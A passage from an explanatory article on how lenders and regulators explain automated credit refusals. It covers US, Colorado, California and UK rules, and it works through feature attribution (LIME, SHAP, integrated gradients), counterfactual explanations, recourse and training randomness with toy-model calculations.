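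The July changes may still affect what an applicant can do with the reasons. Disparate impact occurs when a rule that looks neutral harms a protected group more than others, and the CFPB no longer regards it alone as a violation of ECOA. If a notice cites "age of automobile", the applicant could not establish a violation, in the CFPB's view, just by showing that this factor mostly excludes people of one race. Greenberg Traurig thinks it is unclear whether courts will agree. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations, represented by NCLC and others, sued over the changes on 29 October 2026.

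### Colorado and California

On 1 January 2027, two states will add duties that reach beyond credit. In Colorado, the General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaces a 2024 AI act that the state never implemented. It covers decisions on matters such as loans, jobs, housing, insurance, health care and public benefits. It applies when an automated system's output materially influences the decision, even if a human makes it.

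Within 30 days of an adverse outcome, the organisation must give the person a plain-language description of the decision and the system's role in it. It must also tell her how to find out the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used. She can ask for instructions on correcting wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, for a human to reconsider the decision. The statute does not itself list the principal reasons among the things she must receive, but it requires that a human reviewer have enough information to understand the principal factors behind the system's output. The reviewer may therefore know more about her case than she does.

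The state attorney general proposed to go further in August 2026. MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act* describes draft rules that would have required organisations to give the principal reasons for an outcome, without relying on generic references to "internal policies". This would have extended Regulation B's approach to fields such as employment and housing. The draft was not binding, and the state's Department of Law has since adopted final rules. According to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), the final rules expressly include loan servicing and debt collection and set out when a company can decline a request for human review.

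Under the Colorado statute, lenders will be able to send one letter instead of two if their federal adverse action notice also meets the state's requirements, and they can add a brief statement that they used an automated system. The statute protects trade secrets more than EU law does. A company may withhold them as long as it tells the consumer that it is withholding something, whereas in the EU a supervisory authority or court decides whether it may.

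California's rules, made under its consumer privacy act, require more detail but apply to fewer decisions. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that they cover only systems that substantially replace human decision-making, and only businesses above certain thresholds for revenue or data. A business must tell a consumer who asks what the system is for, how it processed her information to generate the output, what the output was and how the business used it. The requirement to explain how the system processed her information is closer to the European duty to explain the "logic involved" than to Regulation B's list of reasons, and is likely to be just as hard to meet with a neural network.

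### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been in force since 5 February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Article 22B keeps tight restrictions mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin. A British bank that uses only income and debt can therefore refuse people automatically without their explicit consent and without showing that automation is necessary for a contract.

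In return, Article 22C requires safeguards for every significant decision that is solely automated. The bank must give the applicant information about the decision and enable her to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22D lets ministers add to these safeguards by regulation.

Article 22C does not specify that the information must include reasons. A refused applicant can also use the British version of Article 15(1)(h), which still refers to meaningful information about the logic involved. The Court of Justice interpreted the same words in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* after Brexit, so British courts may take the ruling into account but do not have to follow it.

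The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, gives more detail in *Explaining decisions made with AI*, guidance it published in 2020 with the Alan Turing Institute, a research institute for data science and AI. The guidance recommends giving people the rationale for a decision in accessible, non-technical language. This is one of six kinds of explanation it describes. The others cover who is responsible, which data the organisation used, how it sought to make the decision fair, how safely and reliably the system performs, and what effects its use may have. The guidance is not legally binding, and it predates Articles 22A to 22D.

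## Feature attribution: scoring how much each input counted

Unlike a scorecard, a neural network does not assign points to each input feature, so researchers have developed techniques that calculate comparable numbers after training. The result, called a feature attribution, is a positive or negative number for each input feature. With most of these techniques, the numbers add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the score of a reference, which is the person or population the technique compares her with.

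### Splitting the gap by hand

For model A the calculation takes two lines. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, describe a method that they developed at the American bank Wells Fargo for refusal notices. If the model is linear, they multiply each feature's coefficient by the difference between the refused applicant's value and the reference's value. The applicant has an income of 30 and a debt of 10, and the reference person has 40 and 5:

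income: 0.01 × (30 − 40) = −0.10

debt: −0.02 × (10 − 5) = −0.10

The two numbers sum to −0.20, the gap between 0.60 and 0.40. The split is this easy because model A is linear.

In a network, a feature's score can depend on which feature we change first. The neuron from earlier (income minus four times the debt, but never below zero) outputs 20 for the reference person and 0 for the applicant, so we have to divide a drop of 20 between income and debt. If we first lower the reference person's income to 30, the output falls to 10, and raising the debt to 10 then brings it to zero, so each feature accounts for 10. But if we raise the debt first, the output falls straight to zero (40 − 40), and lowering the income then changes nothing, so debt accounts for all 20. The main techniques deal with this problem in different ways.

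### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) looks only at how the model behaves near the applicant. As Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe it, the program works in three steps:

1. It makes up a large number of inputs, for example 5,000, by randomly changing the applicant's features, and runs the real model on each of them.
2. It weights each made-up input by its closeness to the applicant. The weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from her and σ is a width that the user sets. An input at distance σ gets a weight of 0.37, and one twice as far away gets 0.02.
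3. It fits a linear formula to the model's outputs, choosing the coefficients that make the weighted sum of squared errors as small as possible. The formula may use only a few features, so that a person can read it.

The coefficients of this formula are the explanation. The program changes text inputs by deleting words and image inputs by greying out patches.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a model that sorted internet posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on posts not used in training. For one post, LIME gave high weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words that have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. The accuracy figure alone would not have shown that the model was using these words.

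With model A, every made-up person's score fits the bank's formula, so LIME would return 0.01 for income and −0.02 for debt whatever width the user chose. With the neuron, the width matters. If all the made-up people earn at most 35 and owe at least 9, the neuron outputs zero for all of them, since even 35 − 36 is negative, and LIME gives both features a coefficient of zero. If the neighbourhood is wide enough to include people like the reference person, both coefficients differ from zero. The narrow result is correct about small changes but doesn't help someone who wants to know why others got the loan. This is why Nair and colleagues think LIME does not suit refusals when the refused and the approved applicant are far apart.

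Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation when a model is highly nonlinear even for inputs close to the person's own. They suggest measuring how well the formula matches the model's outputs on the made-up inputs and showing the user the result.

### Shapley values and SHAP

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the proceeds of joint work among the participants. They join one at a time, and each is credited with the change in the total when they join. Each person's share is their average credit over all possible orders of joining. To explain a model, we treat the features as the participants, and a feature joins by switching from the reference's value to the applicant's. The neuron's two features can join in two orders, which we have already worked through. Income contributes −10 in one and 0 in the other, so its Shapley value is −5. Debt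 contributes −10 and −20, so its Shapley value is −15.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, turned this idea into SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). It needs a value function, v(S), which gives the model's average output when only the features in the set S have the applicant's values. In the widely used version, the program takes the other features from the reference:

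v(S) = average of f(applicant's values for S, reference's values for the rest)

If the reference is one person, there is nothing to average. If it is a population, the program fills in the missing values from each member in turn. The Shapley value of feature j, out of d features, is then

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with j added) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out j, |S| is the number of features in S, and ! means factorial (3! = 3 × 2 × 1). The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before j. The second is what j adds when it joins them. With two features, only two sets leave out j, and each has a weight of one half, so the formula reduces to the average we took for the neuron.

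Lundberg and Lee proved that, given a value function, only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the attributions add up to the output, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much in every combination. Merrick and Taly (2019) report in *The Explanation Game* that some researchers have speculated that Shapley values may be the only attribution method that complies with the GDPR. The proof cannot support this, because it does not determine the value function. Merrick and Taly found that techniques that rely on the same mathematical guarantee gave very different attributions for the same input, even when computed exactly, because they filled in the missing features differently. For example, Lundberg and Lee's definition draws the missing values from people who share the applicant's known values,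 which can give credit to an input the model ignores if that input is correlated with one the model uses.

Exact calculation quickly becomes impractical as the number of features grows. Each feature can take either the applicant's value or the reference's, so d features allow 2^d mixtures. Six features need 64 runs of the model, and twenty need 1,048,576. If the reference consists of 100 people, explaining one refusal with twenty features takes about 105 million runs.

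Most SHAP programs therefore estimate the values from a sample. Kernel SHAP, one of Lundberg and Lee's methods, runs the model on some of the mixtures and fits a weighted linear formula to the outputs, much as LIME does. Lundberg and Lee derived the weights, which don't depend on a width set by the user, so that fitting all the mixtures would yield exactly the Shapley values. Estimating the values can still be slow. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) explained a model's outputs for 9,000 people in a credit dataset with ten features, using 100 reference people. This took about 24 hours on one high-end graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds per person. Because of the sampling, two runs can also rank the features differently.

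### Gradients and integrated gradients

LIME and Kernel SHAP need only the model's outputs. Someone with access to the network can also use its gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as each input changes slightly. This uses the same calculus as training, but applies it to the inputs instead of the weights, and it covers all inputs at once. For model A, the gradient is 0.01 for income and −0.02 for debt, whatever the input values.

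For the neuron, the applicant's gradient is zero for both features, although the output for her is 20 lower than for the reference person. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, consider this kind of result a basic defect. In their view, if two inputs differ in a single feature and get different outputs, that feature must receive a non-zero attribution. Their method, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a starting point, x′, to the input being explained, x:

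attribution of feature j = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xⱼ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the inputs move gradually from the starting point, here the reference person, to the applicant. At stage α the income is 40 − 10α and the debt is 5 + 5α, so the neuron's total before its cut-off is 20 − 30α. Until α reaches two thirds, this total is positive and the gradient is 1 for income and −4 for debt. After that, both gradients are zero. Income therefore gets an attribution of −10 × 2/3 = −6.7, and debt gets 5 × (−4) × 2/3 = −13.3. These again add up to the whole drop of 20. In general, integrated gradients add up to the whole change in output. For a large network, a computer approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations, however many inputs there are.

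Shapley values gave −5 and −15 for the same neuron and the same two people. Both calculations are correct. The results differ because integrated gradients change all the features together when moving from one person to the other, while Shapley values switch them one at a time. Sundararajan and colleagues give the more extreme example of a function that outputs the smaller of two numbers. When the inputs go from (0, 0) to (1, 3), integrated gradients credit the whole change to the first number, and Shapley values credit half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one result is "somewhat subjective".

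They recommend a starting point at which the network's output is close to zero, such as a black image, so that people can read the attributions without thinking about the starting point. Other researchers have proposed different starting points, and *IG2* (2024) reports no consensus on which is best. Choosing one is harder for loans, because data in tables rarely has a neutral point, as *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes. Model A gives 0.30 even to a person with no income and no debt, who may look neutral. With that person as the starting point, the applicant's income gets +0.30 and her debt −0.20, so her income now counts in her favour, although it counted against her in the first comparison.

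For images, programs usually display attributions as a saliency map, which highlights the most influential parts of the picture. The map can come from gradients, integrated gradients or LIME's grey patches. A doctor could use one to see which part of a scan led a network to suggest a diagnosis, but the map would not show what about that part mattered. In one of Sundararajan and colleagues' examples, the map for a photo of a cabbage butterfly also highlighted the leaf. The network may have used the leaf, or the method may have marked it wrongly, and they found no experimental test that could reliably distinguish such cases. When integrated gradients uses a black image as its starting point, any pixel that is black in the picture gets an attribution of zero because it does not differ from the starting point, even if a dark area is what matters on the scan.

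### Compared with whom?

Suppose the bank compares the applicant with someone who has an income of 30 and a debt of 5. This person scores 0.50, just enough for a loan. The two have the same income, so income gets zero and debt gets the whole gap of −0.10. The applicant, her score and the model are unchanged. The table adds two more people who score exactly 0.50.

| Reference person (income, debt) | Reference's score | Income's attribution | Debt's attribution | Gap |
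|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 5 | 0.60 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.20 |
| 30, 5 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| 40, 10 | 0.50 | −0.10 | 0 | −0.10 |
| 20, 0 | 0.50 | +0.10 | −0.20 | −0.10 |

All four rows are correct, so a bank could choose the third row to blame income in its letter, or the second or fourth to blame debt.

Everyday explanations also depend on a comparison. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) draws on a review of social science research which found that people explain an event by contrasting it with one that did not happen, asking "Why P rather than Q?" even if they leave out the Q. Merrick and Taly think that the person who wants the explanation should choose the comparison deliberately. They looked at a high-income borrower to whom a model gave a 28% risk of default, under a rule that accepts only 15% of applications. Compared with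 all applicants, whose average predicted risk was 14%, recently opened accounts explained most of the gap, and credit score, income and the ratio of debt to income all scored 0.00. Compared with accepted applicants only, whose average risk was 5%, those three features scored 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The first comparison alone would have made them seem irrelevant to the refusal.

Using a whole population as the reference can also hide a feature's effect, because positive and negative attributions cancel out. If half of the reference people earn 40 and the other half earn 20, the applicant's income gets an attribution of −0.10 against the first group and +0.10 against the second, which average to zero.

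In practice the lender chooses the reference. According to Nair and colleagues, lenders commonly use values at or near the best that any applicant has. They consider a percentile such as the median more reasonable, and mention a third option, the nearest point at which the applicant would be approved. Their method works with any reference, so they leave the choice open. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) examined Nair and colleagues' method, for which Wells Fargo later filed a patent application, and argue that American law favours a reference close to the approval threshold. The notice has to explain why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving her, and one of the two methods in the CFPB's commentary compares her with people who only just passed. Such a comparison also best shows her where she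 fell short.

Their argument convincingly rules out comparing her with near-perfect applicants, but the last three people in the table are all exactly at the threshold and still give three different attributions. An experiment by Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, suggests that the same thing happens with realistic models. They trained a model on simulated credit records and compared each refused applicant first with 50 random people who had just passed, then with the 50 people from the same group whom the model treated most like the applicant. Switching between these reference groups changed the leading reason for 32% of the applicants. Replacing the trained model with the simulation's true risk formula, while keeping the reference people the same, changed it for only about 7%.

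One simulated applicant had recently fallen seriously behind on a payment and was using 53% of her available credit. She was compared with two groups that had just passed. The random group also used 53% of their credit on average, so late payments were by far the largest reason for her refusal. Everyone in the similar group had late payments, but they used only 27% of their credit, so credit use became the leading reason. Sudjianto and Burakov chose this case because the change was unusually large. The mathematics of Shapley values gives no reason to prefer one group over the other.

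### What the numbers do not mean

An attribution is not a probability or a share of the blame. Debt's −0.10 does not mean a 10% chance that debt caused the refusal. "Half the gap" cannot generally mean "half responsible" either, because one feature's attribution can exceed the whole gap. In the last row of the table, debt accounts for twice the gap, and in Sudjianto and Burakov's example, late payments contributed 1.87 to a total gap of 1.76 because other features partly offset them. The 1.87 and 1.76 are in log odds, the logarithm of the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment, not in percentage points of risk.

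An attribution is calculated by running the model on altered inputs. The model only reflects patterns among past borrowers, so the attribution doesn't measure cause and effect in the real world. If the applicant paid off her debt with the money she had set aside for rent, her score would rise even though she might become less likely to repay. The simulated applicant's oldest account was more than 24 years old, but the age of her accounts counted against her when she was compared with the random group. Sudjianto and Burakov had built the simulation so that a short credit history lowers the risk of people who use much of their credit. They warn that the result doesn't show that a long history is bad in general.

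Attributions are also unreliable as advice because they do not take the threshold into account. Fixing either her income or her debt would get the applicant the loan, but she might conclude that she has to fix both, because each has an attribution of −0.10 compared with the first reference person.

Shanklin and colleagues describe a case in which the largest attributions point to the wrong features. Suppose a short credit history and high credit use add 4 to the applicant's risk, in log odds, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. Shapley values split the joint effect equally, giving 2 to each feature, so a notice that lists the top two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Correcting the credit use alone would lower her risk by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If the credit use figure in her file were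 wrong, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

### Who uses attributions, and who sees them

The best recent figures come from British finance, where the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey conducted with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), found that 75% of firms already used AI. Of those firms, 81% used some explainability method, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *The Bank of England and the FCA's survey on AI*. The most common methods were feature importance and Shapley values. Feature importance ranks a model's inputs in general, so a refused customer learns nothing from it about her own case. The figures cover all uses of AI in these firms, not just decisions about customers, and they do not extend to hospitals, employers or public bodies.

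Research papers are a rougher guide to which methods are popular, because they show what researchers write about, and an employer or a hospital may use something else or nothing. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) calls local post-hoc techniques, which include LIME and SHAP, the most prominent way of getting an explanation at present. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) reviews 30 surveys that together cover more than 100 techniques. About 82% of the techniques appeared in fewer than five surveys, while LIME and SHAP were among the few that appeared in at least ten.

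A lender can use feature attribution internally without showing its output to the affected person. In the Wells Fargo method, the program calculates an attribution for each group of related features and passes on the names of the groups with the largest attributions. An American notice can list only those names, so the applicant may read "credit use" or "late payments" without learning that a Shapley calculation selected it, how large the number was or with whom the lender compared her. A German lender with a neural network might use attributions to give the weighing of criteria that § 37a requires, but the applicant could not interpret or check them unless the letter also identified the reference used for comparison.

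## Counterfactual explanations: what would have changed the outcome

A counterfactual explanation shows a refused applicant what would have got them the loan, whereas a feature attribution only divides up the gap between two people's scores. In an example from Wachter and colleagues, a borrower who earned £30,000 is refused a loan and learns that she would have got it with an income of £45,000. They define a counterfactual explanation as a statement that the model returned a score because certain variables had certain values, and that other values would have led to a different score if everything else had stayed the same. Ideally, those other values are as close as possible to the person's own.

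### Searching for the nearest approved applicant

Training keeps the data about past borrowers fixed and adjusts the weights. The search for a counterfactual keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the applicant's data. The program looks for the altered data, x′, that make this sum as small as possible:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

x is the applicant's real data, x′ is the altered data, f(x′) is the model's score for the altered data, y′ is the target score (0.50 for the toy bank) and d is a measure of distance. The first part grows as the score moves away from the target, and the second grows as the altered data move away from the real data. The program raises λ, the weight on the first part, until the score is close enough to the target. It also repeats the search from several random starting points, because a search can stop at a solution that is better than those near it but not the best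 overall. The different solutions can serve as alternative explanations.

Wachter and colleagues claim that this informs people "without opening the black box". The applicant learns how the decision depended on facts about her, without needing to know about weights or neurons. The bank may still need access to the network's internals, because their search method uses gradients, but other methods need only the model's outputs. The sceptical objection about approximation mostly doesn't apply here, because the bank can check the result on its real model. The difficulty is that a great many counterfactual statements are true of any one refusal.

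### How the distance decides the answer

To find the nearest approved applicant, the bank has to decide how a thousand euros of income compares with a thousand euros of debt. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each feature by its median absolute deviation (MAD) and adding up the results. The MAD is the median distance between people's values and the median value, so a given change counts for less if people differ widely on that feature. Adding up the changes without squaring them favours explanations that alter only a few features.

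Suppose the MAD in the toy bank's data is 12 for income and 4 for debt. Raising the applicant's income by 10 is then a distance of 10/12 = 0.83, and lowering her debt by 5 is a distance of 5/4 = 1.25, so the income change is nearer. If debts varied more, with a MAD of 8, the debt change would be a distance of only 0.63 and would be nearer. Straight-line distance on the raw figures gives 10 for the income change and 5 for the debt change, so the debt change is nearer by that measure too.

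| Distance | Nearest approved applicant (income, debt) | What the letter would say |
|---|---|---|
| MAD of 12 for income and 4 for debt | 40, 10 | Earn 10,000 euros more |
| MAD of 12 for income and 8 for debt | 30, 5 | Owe 5,000 euros less |
| Straight-line, raw figures | 32, 6 | Earn 2,000 euros more and owe 4,000 less |

All three people score exactly 0.50 on model A.

The effect can be much larger. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, then searched for changes that would give each student an average predicted grade. One student had a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. With straight-line distance on the raw figures, the search returned a grade average of 8.4, on a scale that normally stops at about 4, and an exam score of 20.6. With the MAD, the grade average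 stayed at 2.7 and the exam score rose to 34.9.

The MAD removed the absurd result, but it does not measure how hard a change is for the person. How widely debts vary among a bank's other customers does not affect how easily this applicant could pay off hers. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, imagine one lender whose data make an extra year in a job equivalent to $5,000 of income, and a competitor whose data make it equivalent to $10,000. The two lenders could send the same person different explanations.

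### Two true answers for one refusal

An income of 40 or a debt of 5 would each have brought the applicant to 0.50, and nothing in model A makes either one the real reason. Debt has the larger coefficient, so a thousand euros of debt matters more than a thousand euros of income, but this does not settle whether 5,000 euros of debt matters more than 10,000 euros of income. The refusal depended on both her low income and her high debt, since either change would have prevented it. A letter that mentions only her debt is therefore true but incomplete.

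With two inputs, the bank can easily state both. Wachter and colleagues also favour giving people several counterfactuals, but with twenty inputs there may be hundreds, and the lender normally chooses which to give. Barocas and colleagues point out that it may not choose in the applicant's interest. For example, it can tell her what would qualify her for a loan at a high interest rate without telling her how to get a low one. Sending her many more counterfactuals would limit the lender's power over what she learns, but would also gradually reveal the model.

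A search for the smallest change that would reverse the decision also favours factors on which the applicant narrowly fell short, whereas an American notice lists those on which she fell furthest short. A counterfactual may therefore omit the factor that counted most against her because it would have to change so much.

### From the bank's file to the applicant's life

"With an income of 40,000 euros we would have approved the loan" describes what the model does when only one number in the file changes. The applicant may read it as advice to find a better-paid job, which could change other numbers in the file too.

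Suppose the bank adds years in the current job to model A:

score = 0.01 × income − 0.02 × debt + 0.02 × years in job + 0.2

If the applicant has been in her job for five years, she still scores 0.30 − 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.40, and an income of 40,000 euros would still bring her to 0.50. She finds a job that pays that much and applies again. Her years in the job are now zero, so she scores 0.40 − 0.20 + 0 + 0.20 = 0.40 and the bank refuses her again. If she had stayed for two more years, a raise to 36,000 euros would have been enough. The bank's statement was true, but by changing jobs to act on it she lost the 0.10 she had for her years in the job. Barocas and colleagues use the same pair of features to make this point, and add that a letter mentioning only income doesn't warn her that changing jobs could hurt her.

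People also tend to hear counterfactuals as claims about causes. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, asked 93 people to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. One group considered only a list of factors, such as having an advanced degree or owning an office plant. A second group also learned that an AI system had used these factors to predict that Tom earned less than £30,000. A third group also read counterfactuals, for example that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant. This third group was more willing to recommend the changes to Tom, although it did not rate the factors as significantly better predictors of salary than the group that saw only the prediction. In a second experiment, a warning that such systems capture correlations and not necessarily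 causes weakened the effect.

An office plant won't raise Tom's salary, whatever the system predicts. The loan applicant, however, wants to change the bank's score, which depends on every input the model uses. If the model counted office plants in her favor, buying one would help her get the loan.

Causal relations between features don't matter to someone who only wants to check her file for mistakes. A clerk who types the wrong debt into the file does not change her income, so one can treat mistakes in the data as independent of each other. Wachter and colleagues left causal relations out of their method partly for this reason.

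### Actionable and causal recourse

*Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) turns counterfactuals into advice by restricting the search to changes a person can make. This rules out impossible changes, such as losing a doctorate or holding half a credit card. The program then looks for the easiest feasible change. Difficulty depends on how far the person would have to move relative to other people, for example from the 30th to the 50th percentile of savings. The result is a "flipset", a list of alternative sets of changes, each of which would reverse the decision.

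For a linear model, the program can also prove that no feasible change would work. Ustun and colleagues tested models trained on data about 30,000 credit card customers and found that a setting with little effect on accuracy determined how many refused people could do anything to get approved. Some could do nothing because the model used an input recording whether they had ever defaulted. The developers could replace it with one recording only recent defaults. For a neural network, the program might find feasible changes by using a linear approximation around the applicant, but it could not prove that none exist.

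Choosing a counterfactual explanation requires knowing what the person can change and how hard it would be, which varies from person to person. A lender could learn more by collecting data on applicants' health, families and plans, but Barocas and colleagues object that this would invade their privacy in order to give them more control over their lives.

Ustun and colleagues' program also assumes that changing one feature leaves the others alone. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, replace this assumption with a structural causal model, a set of equations for how each feature depends on the others. In their example, a lender approves people if their salary plus five times their bank balance is at least $225,000. Someone with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 reaches only $200,000. The counterfactuals that change only one feature are a salary of $100,000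 or a balance of $30,000. But if people save 30% of their salary, a raise to $85,000 is enough, because it also adds $3,000 to the balance and brings the total to $225,000 (85,000 + 5 × 28,000).

For 50 people in a German credit dataset, recommendations taken from the nearest counterfactual required on average 39% more effort than causal recommendations with one type of model, and 65% more with another. To follow the nearest counterfactual, one 32-year-old man would have to wait six years, whereas the causal recommendation was to wait one year and borrow $800 less. The researchers obtained the causal equations by fitting straight lines to the data, so the reduction in effort is real only if those equations are right.

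A bank can rarely know that the changes it recommends to a rejected applicant will work. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2020) proved that when changing one feature affects others, no amount or type of data can in general guarantee that a recommendation will work unless the true equations linking the features are known. Two sets of equations can fit all observations and even all randomised experiments equally well, yet imply different results for the same person. The paper proposes recommending steps that are likely to succeed, either by averaging over many plausible equations or by estimating what happens to similar people. Both methods still need a correct diagram of which features influence which. Even good advice can fail if the bank retrains its model before the applicant reapplies.

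### Changes nobody can make, suggest or see

Suppose a lender's network uses age, and the smallest change that would get a 32-year-old applicant approved is being 38. This explains the refusal as well as a statement about her debt would, but a program for actionable recourse would leave it out because she can't act on it today. Barocas and colleagues warn that counterfactuals chosen because they are easy to act on may conceal that a decision depended largely on characteristics the person cannot change, and may leave her believing she controlled the outcome. Ustun and colleagues acknowledge that the actions in a flipset do not reflect the principal reasons for a prediction. Whether the applicant can change a feature is useful for deciding what to advise her, but it is a poor guide to whether that feature was a reason for the refusal.

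Some counterfactuals would be unlawful or offensive to offer as recommendations but are still useful as evidence. For one Black student, the law school network produced a counterfactual that amounts to "with an exam score of 33.5, and if you were white, your predicted grade would be average". This is evidence that the prediction depended on race, because the search penalises every change and would have left race alone if changing it had not helped. However, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that the network ignores race. The counterfactuals for white students left it unchanged, although the same network scored them. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* imagines a job applicant, Kenji, who would have got the job with one more year of experience, which is the nearest change, but also if he had been white. The second counterfactual matters far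 more to a court. Sometimes discrimination shows up only when several attributes are changed together, since a model might reject someone who would have succeeded as a white man but not as a white woman or as a man of their own race.

With images and text, the smallest change that alters the output can be one that nobody would notice. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered very slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. For instance, a few faint changes to a photo can make the network label it as a different object. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, show that adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations have formally the same definition, since both are the smallest change to the input that changes the output. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (2021) examines this similarity in methods designed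 for recourse.

Wachter and colleagues knew of the problem. They replied that research on adversarial examples used unsuitable distance measures, which spread tiny changes over many pixels, and that the altered images fell slightly outside the range of real images. Browne and Swift reject both replies. Other researchers had fooled networks in most cases by changing a single pixel, the sparsest possible change, and altered images still fooled networks after someone had printed and photographed them. Browne and Swift argue that the difference depends on whether the inputs mean anything to people. "If your income had been higher" is an explanation because people know what income is, while a statement about the brightness of one pixel means nothing to them. They conclude that explaining networks that work on raw data requires finding out what their hidden layers represent. According to *The Intriguing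 Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2020), others describe the difference as one between flipping a decision and explaining it.

An explanation needs meaningful inputs, but they are not enough. A network could approve the applicant at an income of 30,010 euros and refuse her again at 30,020. "With ten euros more, we would have approved the loan" would then be understandable and true, but it would describe an accident of the network's calculation more than a reason to do with income. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) note in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* that an applicant who hears she needs $14,000 in her account assumes that $15,000 would also be enough, and that the advice will still hold when she is two years older. With a complex model, both assumptions can be false.

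One proposal is for the provider to attach a card stating the conditions under which the counterfactual holds. In the example given, savings of 100 German marks or more would secure the loan as long as the applicant did not open a checking account, while a change of job might alter the result. The model was a decision tree, so the provider could read these conditions from its branches. A deep network has no such branches, so the provider would have to establish the conditions in some other way.

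## Chance in training and in the explanation itself

Suppose the toy bank's engineers retrain their model on the same past borrowers with the same settings, and change only the random choices. According to the second premise of the sceptical argument, the new model could be just as accurate but approve the applicant. This does happen with neural networks, and chance can also affect the explanation when a program calculates it later.

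### Where the chance comes from

The starting weights are random, and the order of the batches usually is too. Many engineers also use dropout, which switches off a random selection of neurons at each training step so that the result does not depend on just a few of them. A program derives these random choices from a starting number called the seed, so using the same seed again repeats them.

The hardware can add variation that the seed does not control. Computers round sums, so the order of addition can slightly change the total. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A graphics processor splits a long sum into many parts, and the order in which it combines them can vary. These small differences can grow over thousands of training steps. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon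 Effect in Machine Learning*, advise engineers who want to reproduce a run to record the random state behind each source of chance separately, along with the software and hardware. They warn that even this does not remove all variation.

This matters because training a network does not always end in the same place. Training a linear model such as model A normally does, because there is one best set of coefficients and the program reaches it from any starting point. Networks lack convexity, the mathematical property that guarantees this, and *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) notes that two of them can therefore give very different outputs for the same case even after training on identical data. A network's error has many low points, and their number grows exponentially with the number of weights, according to *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (Lockfisch, Schwethelm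 and colleagues, 2025). Training moves the weights downhill from wherever they start, so the starting weights help determine which low point training reaches.

### Three models, one applicant

To see what this can do to one person, imagine that two further training runs give the bank models B and C, and that all three models predict past borrowers' repayment equally well. (They are stand-ins for networks, since real linear models would not differ like this.)

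Model B: score = 0.018 × income − 0.004 × debt − 0.1

Model C: score = 0.002 × income − 0.012 × debt + 0.58

All three give the reference person (income 40, debt 5) a score of 0.60. The table shows how they treat the applicant (income 30, debt 10).

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant's score | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Decision | Refuse | Refuse | Approve |
| Income's attribution | −0.10 | −0.18 | −0.02 |
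| Debt's attribution | −0.10 | −0.02 | −0.06 |
| Her score if she cuts her debt to 5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Her score if she raises her income to 40 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.54 |

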